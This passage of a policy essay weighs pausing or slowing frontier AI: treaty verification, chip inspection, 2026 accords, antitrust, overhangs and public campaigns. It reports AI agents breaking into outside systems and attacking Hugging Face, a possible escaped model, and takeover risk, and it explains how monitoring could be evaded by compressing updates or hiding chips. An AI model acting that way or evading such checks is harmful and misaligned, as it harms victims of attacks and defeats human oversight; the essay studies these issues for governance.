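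Sixteen H100s can do at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At that speed, they would need about a week to reach the level where monitoring begins and two years to reach the banned level. Training would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the rules on monitoring fairly easily, but couldn't quickly train a model above the banned level.

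This protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would be 243 times smaller after five years, and sixteen H100s could do in about three days what had once taken them two years. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. The research restrictions are its most intrusive part, because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were thinking about. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

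Every country would have to comply with the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They estimate that an American pause alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause might last a couple of years before somebody else did. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

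Plan A treats a ban as a serious option but doubts that it would last. Alexander points to the US-Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Plan A would rather use the years of cooperation to make progress on alignment with better models. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. The choice between a ban and Plan A depends largely on whether the deal or the control of more capable AI is more likely to fail first.

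### What inspectors would look for

Both plans start with chips, because large training runs need thousands of them, a lot of electricity, and parts that only a few companies make. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out whether the owner is using them to train a new model or to run an existing one.

One clue that chips are training a model is how much data they exchange. A model answering questions sends out mostly text, whereas chips training a model together must keep exchanging large updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, one update might be a terabyte. Chips normally exchange updates within seconds, but if inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one would take 28 hours. However, developers can compress their updates and exchange them less often. By one rough estimate, this could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold, which a patient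 developer might accept in order to cheat.

Inspectors could also record what goes into and out of the chips, rerun a random sample of the computations on separate computers, and check that the results match. If the records are complete and inspectors rerun one computation in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a cheat who hides 1,000 forbidden computations and a 99.3% chance of catching one who hides 5,000.

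Inspection can also reveal secrets. If the inspectors own the computer that reruns the other country's computations, they could learn its algorithms and read its citizens' conversations with AI. If the inspected country owns the computer, the inspectors can't be sure what it is running. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a result without revealing anything else. But in one small test, a proof took over a million times as much work as the original computation, so inspectors would need to demand very few of them.

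Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check compliance with some AI rules, but expects severe political trouble over inspecting mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. An army might let a rival inspect a data centre but not the software in its drones. Harack argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's secrets.

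No method helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues worry more about the number of hidden chips than the percentage. For a country with ten million H100s, 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, more than 9,000 times as many as the treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster. A leaked or newly discovered algorithm could make those chips dangerous much sooner than expected.

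### Who decides, and who is watched?

Deciding what counts as a violation is harder than detecting one. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators think this is too dangerous but Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree on a ban. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute this way, and that neither country would expose its economy to destruction without first knowing how they would resolve disagreements. China might deliberately provoke the destruction if its economy depended less on AI than America's did.

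One of the plan's authors replied that they had deliberately left the procedure open, would welcome a better one, and still thought bargaining with good information was safer than the current race. That may be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't address the objection that leaders might refuse to sign. The draft treaty has a clearer procedure, though it gives each superpower a veto.

The essay also argues that China probably won't think it needs rescuing. The United States may have better AI models, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may expect to catch up. The plan's author agreed that this would weaken China's motive to sign, but pointed out that it would strengthen the United States' motive. A leader that expects to stay ahead is usually the hardest to persuade, as the Stafford and Trager model of repeated races also suggests.

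The monitoring might threaten ordinary people most. According to the essay, Plan A would guarantee that nobody keeps users' text on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100 chips, but the equivalent of as many as 100 billion H100s would have no such guarantee. If people used AI for business, politics and private advice, governments could watch nearly everything. The author replied that the plan would still work with much more privacy, and that a secretive race would also give governments dangerous powers. But a privacy rule is easy to remove later, and neither superpower would have much reason to defend the other's citizens.

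Another group of critics thinks Plan A is too open. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that free publication would help somebody discover an algorithm so efficient that controls on chips no longer mattered. The reader proposed restricting what researchers may tell each other and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the dangerous algorithm and could use it in secret. A third suggested limiting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, which might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years without building up the computing power that would make a collapse of Plan A so dangerous.

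### What governments and companies have signed

The agreements that existed in early December 2026 are far weaker than either plan.

| Agreement | Who joined | What is binding | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Nothing in law | Whatever the companies and their auditors publish |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | The two governments | No formal AI agreement | Whether the talks take place |
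| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | No deadlines or common risk limits | Any test results that signatories publish |
| UN appeal, 23 November | Nobody yet, as it is a request by the secretary-general | Nothing | Whether countries begin negotiating |

The White House Accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company promises internal controls on its frontier models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of these measures limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it.

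President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws, and its supporters read it very differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish frank reports, since it is easier to criticise a company for breaking a public promise than for failing to do something it never promised.

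The agreement with China came out of President Xi's state visit to Washington. Economic officials from the two countries had already discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The governments then announced a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and the Chinese State Council writes "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

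The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). An incident channel between the two governments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American model attacked Chinese computers and Beijing suspected the US government. But a channel only helps if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

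China's public position sounds more favourable to controls than America's. Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to slowing down or admitting inspectors. Beijing also objects to American chip controls, so it might distrust a plan that starts with chip controls, even joint ones.

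The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that did, but Google and Meta were not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Two weeks after the Call, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could eventually bind more countries than a bilateral deal, but it would need American and Chinese support to limit frontier development.

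### When competition law forbids restraint

American companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay better products could easily count as one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An AI pause would have a better purpose, but it too would be an agreement among rivals not to compete on technology.

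A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Lawyers for an AI company would have to distinguish a joint pause from that case, and a cautious executive might not want to test the distinction in court.

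Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to some kinds of cooperation. Companies may jointly ask the government for regulation, and they can usually develop common safety tests if they don't use the tests to exclude competitors or fix output. A company may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. Before making a legally riskier agreement, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to sue, though a favourable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

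The government could remove most of the antitrust risk. During the 2020 pandemic, it let medical suppliers coordinate under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies in approved agreements from antitrust claims. Congress could pass a similar exemption for AI safety, or require every company to observe the same limit. The Trump administration prefers to let the companies police themselves, so any joint slowdown would depend on the kind of private agreement that antitrust law restricts most.

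## Should AI development be slowed or paused?

Both strategies involve slowing down, but at different times. A developer with a six-month lead can use those months to slow down only once. People who trust a careful leader want it to save that time for when its models are nearly dangerous, so they resist stopping early. People who want coordination would stop sooner, because governments need time to negotiate, and an agreement reached halfway through an intelligence explosion would probably come too late.

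### The argument in 2022

A few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Katja Grace noticed that people who feared AI would cause human extinction were willing to try to design a safe superintelligence but, oddly, thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) goes through their reasons.

One objection to slowing AI development was that it would mostly hold back careful American developers, so reckless ones would win. Another was that calls to slow down would alienate AI researchers whose goodwill mattered. Grace replied that most researchers don't want to destroy the world either. The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies suggests she was right.

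Others thought it hopeless to coordinate the whole world, but Grace pointed out that countries often hold back valuable technologies without a treaty. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans. However, few of these technologies offered as large a prize for being first as AGI might.

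Grace also doubted that AI is an arms race at all, and used a simple game to show why. Two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, but takes 10 units from the other player if the other doesn't build. But if anybody builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each player loses 10.

If your rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0, so building is better if *p* is below 45%. If your rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. Grace works through the case of 50%.

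This version assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to the rival. If it is ten times worse, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90% because holding back does not prevent a disaster caused by the rival. Many people who worry about AI put the risk between these limits. They should race if they are sure their rival will, but stop if they can be sure it will stop too. That gives them good reason to seek an agreement but little reason to stop alone.

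Grace was less certain whether developers should save a limited slowdown until AI is nearly dangerous. But in even one extra year, some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful, and political attitudes can change fast, as they did at the start of the covid pandemic.

### Preparing to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the means to slow AI development later, but not for a slowdown yet. Their reasons were that AI companies may soon automate their own research and that nobody can currently slow the whole field. Dean Ball, who signed, expects any slowdown to be temporary and to leave progress faster than it is today, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Someone who opposes a pause can accept all of this, which helps explain why so many people signed.

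IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at over 1,300 and has assessed their claims. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises IFP's finding that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. IFP still favours preparing, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce badly designed laws.

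### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In 2026 he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

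His plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

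Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November he proposed a law that would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The law would impose his 60–90-day wait before new models help with AI research, which a government agency could lengthen.

But Amodei rejects a pause. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

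The third reason matters most, because the benefits are worth little if the technology destroys the people meant to enjoy them. Amodei says that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. A year or two of extra time could be enough if the remaining problems are mostly careful engineering, but probably not if nobody yet knows what kind of solution would work for superintelligence.

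Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. Amodei wants about that much time for safety work, so a leader with that advantage might not need China's agreement. The present lead is much shorter.

### Stopping first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies should resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead, and look for ways to slow China down.

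This plan follows from Lifland's belief that making AI safe will take many years, more than any American lead could provide. It also depends on whether Chinese leaders would see a pause as proof of good faith or as a chance to catch up while the Americans waited. The US Treasury has refused to pause on the grounds that China won't. Grace answered a similar argument in 2022, saying that if it is true, China is in an excellent position to propose a joint slowdown.

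How much harm a failed pause would do depends on what the American lead consists of. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its roughly nine-to-one lead in computing power. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese company's research speed with at most 29% of its own chips and use the rest for safety work and customers.

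If Parrack is right, the United States could use up its research lead and later regain it. The argument fails if China gets around the chip controls, and is weaker if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

A pause in the United States might also slow China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer good ideas to steal. The essay *America First* suggests that a slowdown among American companies alone could therefore slow the whole field, but calls this speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a typical Chinese model's ability comes from American models.

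Some people would stop AI development without any plan for China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is now irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier developer, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz disagreed in August, though less confidently than two weeks earlier.

### Christiano's case for stopping before the dangerous moment

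Paul Christiano helped invent the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT from human judgments, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%, and much higher than 10% if companies race ahead without precautions.

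Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress, the search for better ways of building and training models, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. His reason is that theft is a serious problem for the careful leader strategy. If a company builds a very powerful model and holds it back for safety reasons, a spy might steal the model or the method for making it. The company would then have little time to pause, however long its lead had been.

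On this view, the lead is worth saving only if it is secure, and the companies need time to secure it. Stopping now would therefore make it possible to stop later. Someone who wants the United States to win could accept this argument without expecting any agreement with China. Amodei partly acts on it, since one purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay is to improve the security of its model weights.

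But a company that pauses development to improve its security needs its rivals to pause too. If protecting the weights takes a year and a competitor is three months behind, the competitor will take the lead long before the work is done, perhaps with worse security. Christiano asks all the leading developers to pause, which would require either a law or an agreement that antitrust law makes risky.

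### How much time would each measure gain?

Most proposed measures are much milder than a pause. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long some of them would delay full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stronger measure, a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable.

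| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before new models do AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
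| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The six-week delay does so little because the company's other research continues. Anthropic's staff keep looking for better training methods and testing them with the models they already have, so the run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, for example, a 42-day delay would set their research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days.

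A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Each generation helps to build the next, so a late start for one makes all the later ones later too. Suppose that AI capability grows in proportion to the capability of the models doing the research, and doubles every 60 days if new models start work at once. With a wait of *L* days, the growth rate *s* is the solution of

*s* = *k*e^(−*sL*),

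where *k* is the growth rate without a wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time from 60 days to 69, and a 75-day wait lengthens it to 101. Over three doublings, the shorter wait adds 27 days and the longer one about four months. These are invented numbers, but they show how a short wait adds up when companies repeat it.

A cap on computing power slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when new models are improving fast. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore favors combining the two if politically feasible. But Larsen and Dean think the year gained from a cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to negotiate something more lasting.

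Lifland's estimates are medians from wide ranges. For the 60–90-day wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company could weaken the rule by arguing that its latest model isn't different enough to count as new.

The underlying forecasts also depend heavily on a few assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to give more weight to judging whether a good test result will be useful in the real world, a skill that is hard to train. If AI improves at this as fast as at other research skills, the model's forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts is June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that speed, the date is February 2029. This 20-month difference is several times the estimated effect of a 60–90-day wait, so the estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

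### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. He had already written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to remind them of their promises to stop if their AI became too dangerous. OpenAI had just treated one of its models, Astra, as having reached the company's "critical" danger level. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but showed no interest in an extended pause.

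Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who objected that a pause now would make an AI takeover more likely. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a later pause to make sure the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, aligned, and able to align their successors. The careful leader would pause at the same point, although Patel applies this timing to the whole world.

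Supporters of a slowdown have suggested specific ways to use the time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement, would use it to understand how models work internally, train independent auditors, investigate individual failures and prepare for engineered diseases. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would have companies make their models more reliable and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Christiano would secure model weights. Researchers can do most of this with existing models, so they don't need to wait until AI is more dangerous. Teaching AI to align its successors may have to wait, because today's models might not be capable enough.

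Companies could also do more safety work without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

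So a pause is not the only way to give safety researchers more resources. But Gan limited how much service customers could lose and how long progress could be delayed, so the model can show little of what a long pause might achieve. In Gan's earlier model, a common rule with no limit on delay cut the same 75% to 6%. The two models are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that extra computing power is a better substitute for a short delay than for a long one.

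### Would chips and ideas pile up?

Patel also objects that data centres would keep growing during a pause. When the pause ended, companies would have far more computing power than before and might use it all at once, which would make progress faster and harder to control. People often call this stored-up potential an overhang.

A rough calculation shows how much an overhang might matter. Suppose dangerous AI is a year of work away, computing power grows 2.8-fold each year (as in ronbodkin's model), and research speed rises with the square root of computing power (roughly what Parrack's figures imply). If companies stop research for a year but keep adding chips at the same rate, their research will be about 1.7 times faster when they resume than before they stopped.

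| Length of pause | When dangerous AI arrives | Time from the end of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months from now | 12 months |
| One year | 20 months from now | 8 months |
| Two years | 29 months from now | 5 months |

The overhang cancels about a third of a one-year pause, so the pause still delays the danger by eight months. The more serious drawback is that safety researchers would have only eight months, instead of twelve, with the models that most resemble the dangerous ones. The pause is worthwhile if they can make good use of it, but may not be if they need those later models to make progress. This calculation leaves out AI's growing contribution to research, which could shorten those eight months further.

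Better methods can also accumulate during a pause. Anthropic's training delay allows this on a small scale, since its researchers keep improving their methods while they wait. Christiano's proposal would largely avoid this by pausing the search for better methods, but companies could still accumulate chips. To prevent both kinds of overhang, a pause would have to cover research and limit the number of new chips, or the rules would have to make companies phase in the extra chips. That works only if somebody can still enforce the rules when the pause ends. The overhang is most dangerous if the pause collapses because a government or company breaks it.

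By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter" and humanity might lose its best chance of ever building superintelligence. This worry and the overhang objection can't both be fully right, because many chips will pile up only if investors keep paying for them, in which case the field will have no trouble restarting. Companies could still sell access to their existing models under most of the proposed pauses, so investment would probably fall without disappearing.

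In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argues that the danger of stopping for too long is small, because people won't forget about a technology that is supposed to be so good. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has more reason to object, because even a short delay could be too long.

### Would a pause need a surveillance state?

In November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt specialised systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He used to prefer narrower technical rules, but says AI companies blocked them for years. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

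A short pause would need much less than that. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors inside the companies could check this, and they think the US government could impose the requirement almost immediately. Inspectors would mostly watch a few large companies, not private citizens.

Enforcing a pause would become more intrusive over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and 15 in eight. Governments would then have to look for forbidden training in ordinary offices, or slow this decline by controlling what researchers may study, as the MIRI researchers' draft treaty would. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two, but much stronger against the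 indefinite pause Hendrycks proposed.

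## Do public campaigns help or harm?

A pause that lasts longer than one company's lead needs a law or a treaty, and politicians rarely make either without pressure. Some people who worry about AI would rather advise companies and officials in private than create that pressure. They often want a careful developer to lead, and that developer would need support in government and time without interference. Others want to alarm voters, because they expect governments to negotiate limits only when voters demand it.

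### The case for staying quiet

Public warnings about AI can make people more eager to build it. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky's years of warnings about AGI helped speed it up. A new campaign can't reveal much that investors don't already know, but a warning that AI is dangerously powerful may still persuade a president that the race is worth winning. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

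Campaigns also provoke opponents. In August 2025, after several states had proposed AI safety laws, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future. It had more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted strict rules. If one party adopted AI safety as its cause, the other might oppose it for that reason. That would make a treaty harder to approve, because it needs the votes of two thirds of the US Senate.

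Public campaigns might frighten a legislature into passing crude rules. In the November 2026 post that also played down the danger of stopping for too long, Katja Grace argues that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI by accident, which she would welcome. She also rejects the idea that the public is "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake.

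Grace is probably right about rules that burden every developer equally. But a law that made models hard to release and ignored internal deployment would encourage companies to keep their best systems to themselves. It would slow sales more than research, and the public would know less.

Advocates can also lose access to AI companies. Anthropic probably wouldn't have let METR's staff work inside the company if they had been protesting by blocking its entrance. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Small groups can't easily handle legal demands like these.

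### The case for going public

Insiders who want an AI company to slow down have to argue against their own financial interests, their friends at the company and its investors. Voters and governments can push for slowing down from outside. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks the public could have more influence on the outcome than the AI companies, since the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority.

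Another argument concerns consent. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. This objection would hold even if Altman had judged the risks perfectly, because other people would still bear them.

Campaigners need to know what to ask for once they have the public's attention. In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) complained that people worried about AI had spent a decade studying how to build it safely, had hardly considered asking governments to ban dangerous systems, and so had no plan when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. robo predicted that 40% of people would at some point realise that AI could take over, and asked who was preparing for that. Several detailed plans now exist, including the draft treaty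 and Plan A.

### Did private moderation undercut calls for a halt?

In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its views. Leahy wanted all progress towards AGI to stop. He and Gabe kept meeting people who privately agreed but considered a halt infeasible. In public, these people backed milder policies and avoided saying what they really wanted so that politicians would take them seriously.

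The complaint is that this made a halt less feasible. Politicians told Leahy and Gabe that most safety experts disagreed with them. Companies could cite responsible scaling policies, which are safety policies like Anthropic's, as proof that there was an acceptable way to continue. According to the post, people who felt trapped by the Overton window (the range of opinions that sound respectable) were themselves helping to set it.

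Readers raised good objections to the post. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Many safety researchers may not have wanted a halt, in which case their silence concealed nothing. An animal-welfare campaigner added that successful movements usually need people who compromise. The post had singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence", but he published an essay that same week saying that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk significantly.

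But the post identified a real problem with testimony. Another reader recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023, when a senator asked Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The senator brought up jobs, and Altman talked about them. He said that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world" only after another witness objected.

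Later events partly support Leahy and Gabe, since Anthropic has dropped the promise in its scaling policy to stop if safeguards fell behind. This shows that getting a company to accept a moderate demand can be easier than holding it to that demand, but it doesn't show that asking for a halt would have worked better.

### What voters already think

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

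Voters in both parties share the concern about AI, and few people think either party handles it better. So campaigns have not made AI a partisan issue among voters so far, despite fears that they would.

Support for stopping depends more on the wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. That question combines two issues, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could say yes without having thought about superintelligence.

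Opinion was similar before most of the campaigning. In April 2023, 69% of the 20,810 American adults YouGov polled supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The research group Rethink Priorities put a differently worded question to 2,444 adults that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but campaigners clearly didn't have to create a majority. Wiblin thinks the majority needs to care more. A politician can safely ignore a view that 64% of people hold if hardly any of them vote on it.

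Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell to make people care about the risk from AI. Members would endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" to recruit more members. They might write to friends, talk to politicians, or ring actual bells across a city at eight every evening. The statement would stay fixed so that the message doesn't drift. Politicians would learn from it that people are frightened, but not which law to pass.

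### What two open letters changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. Google was already working on its Gemini models, and Musk launched xAI that summer.

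The letter had more effect on politicians. Twelve members of the European Parliament cited it in April when they called for a world summit on AI, though they found parts of it alarmist and shared only some of its concerns. Britain hosted such a summit in November, a few days after President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. The letter probably helped make these subjects respectable, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed officials without it. A second statement, in May, compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask developers to stop. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

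There is little sign that the pause letter attracted competitors. Microsoft had agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI two months earlier.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 people had signed within a few months. In an accompanying poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. The institute commissioned the poll for its own campaign, but neutral pollsters have found similar results.

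No country with a frontier developer has passed such a ban. Senator Sanders proposed one in September 2026, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, and the attack is a simpler explanation for his proposal than the previous year's statement. The statement can't have prompted the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to test advanced AI for loss of control, since they introduced it three weeks before the statement came out. But people on both the left and the right signed the statement, which makes its demand harder to dismiss as one party's cause.

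### What the nuclear freeze achieved

The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s is a useful precedent because it also asked two rival powers to stop together. In its founding appeal, written in 1980, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In June 1982 up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums that autumn approved a freeze.

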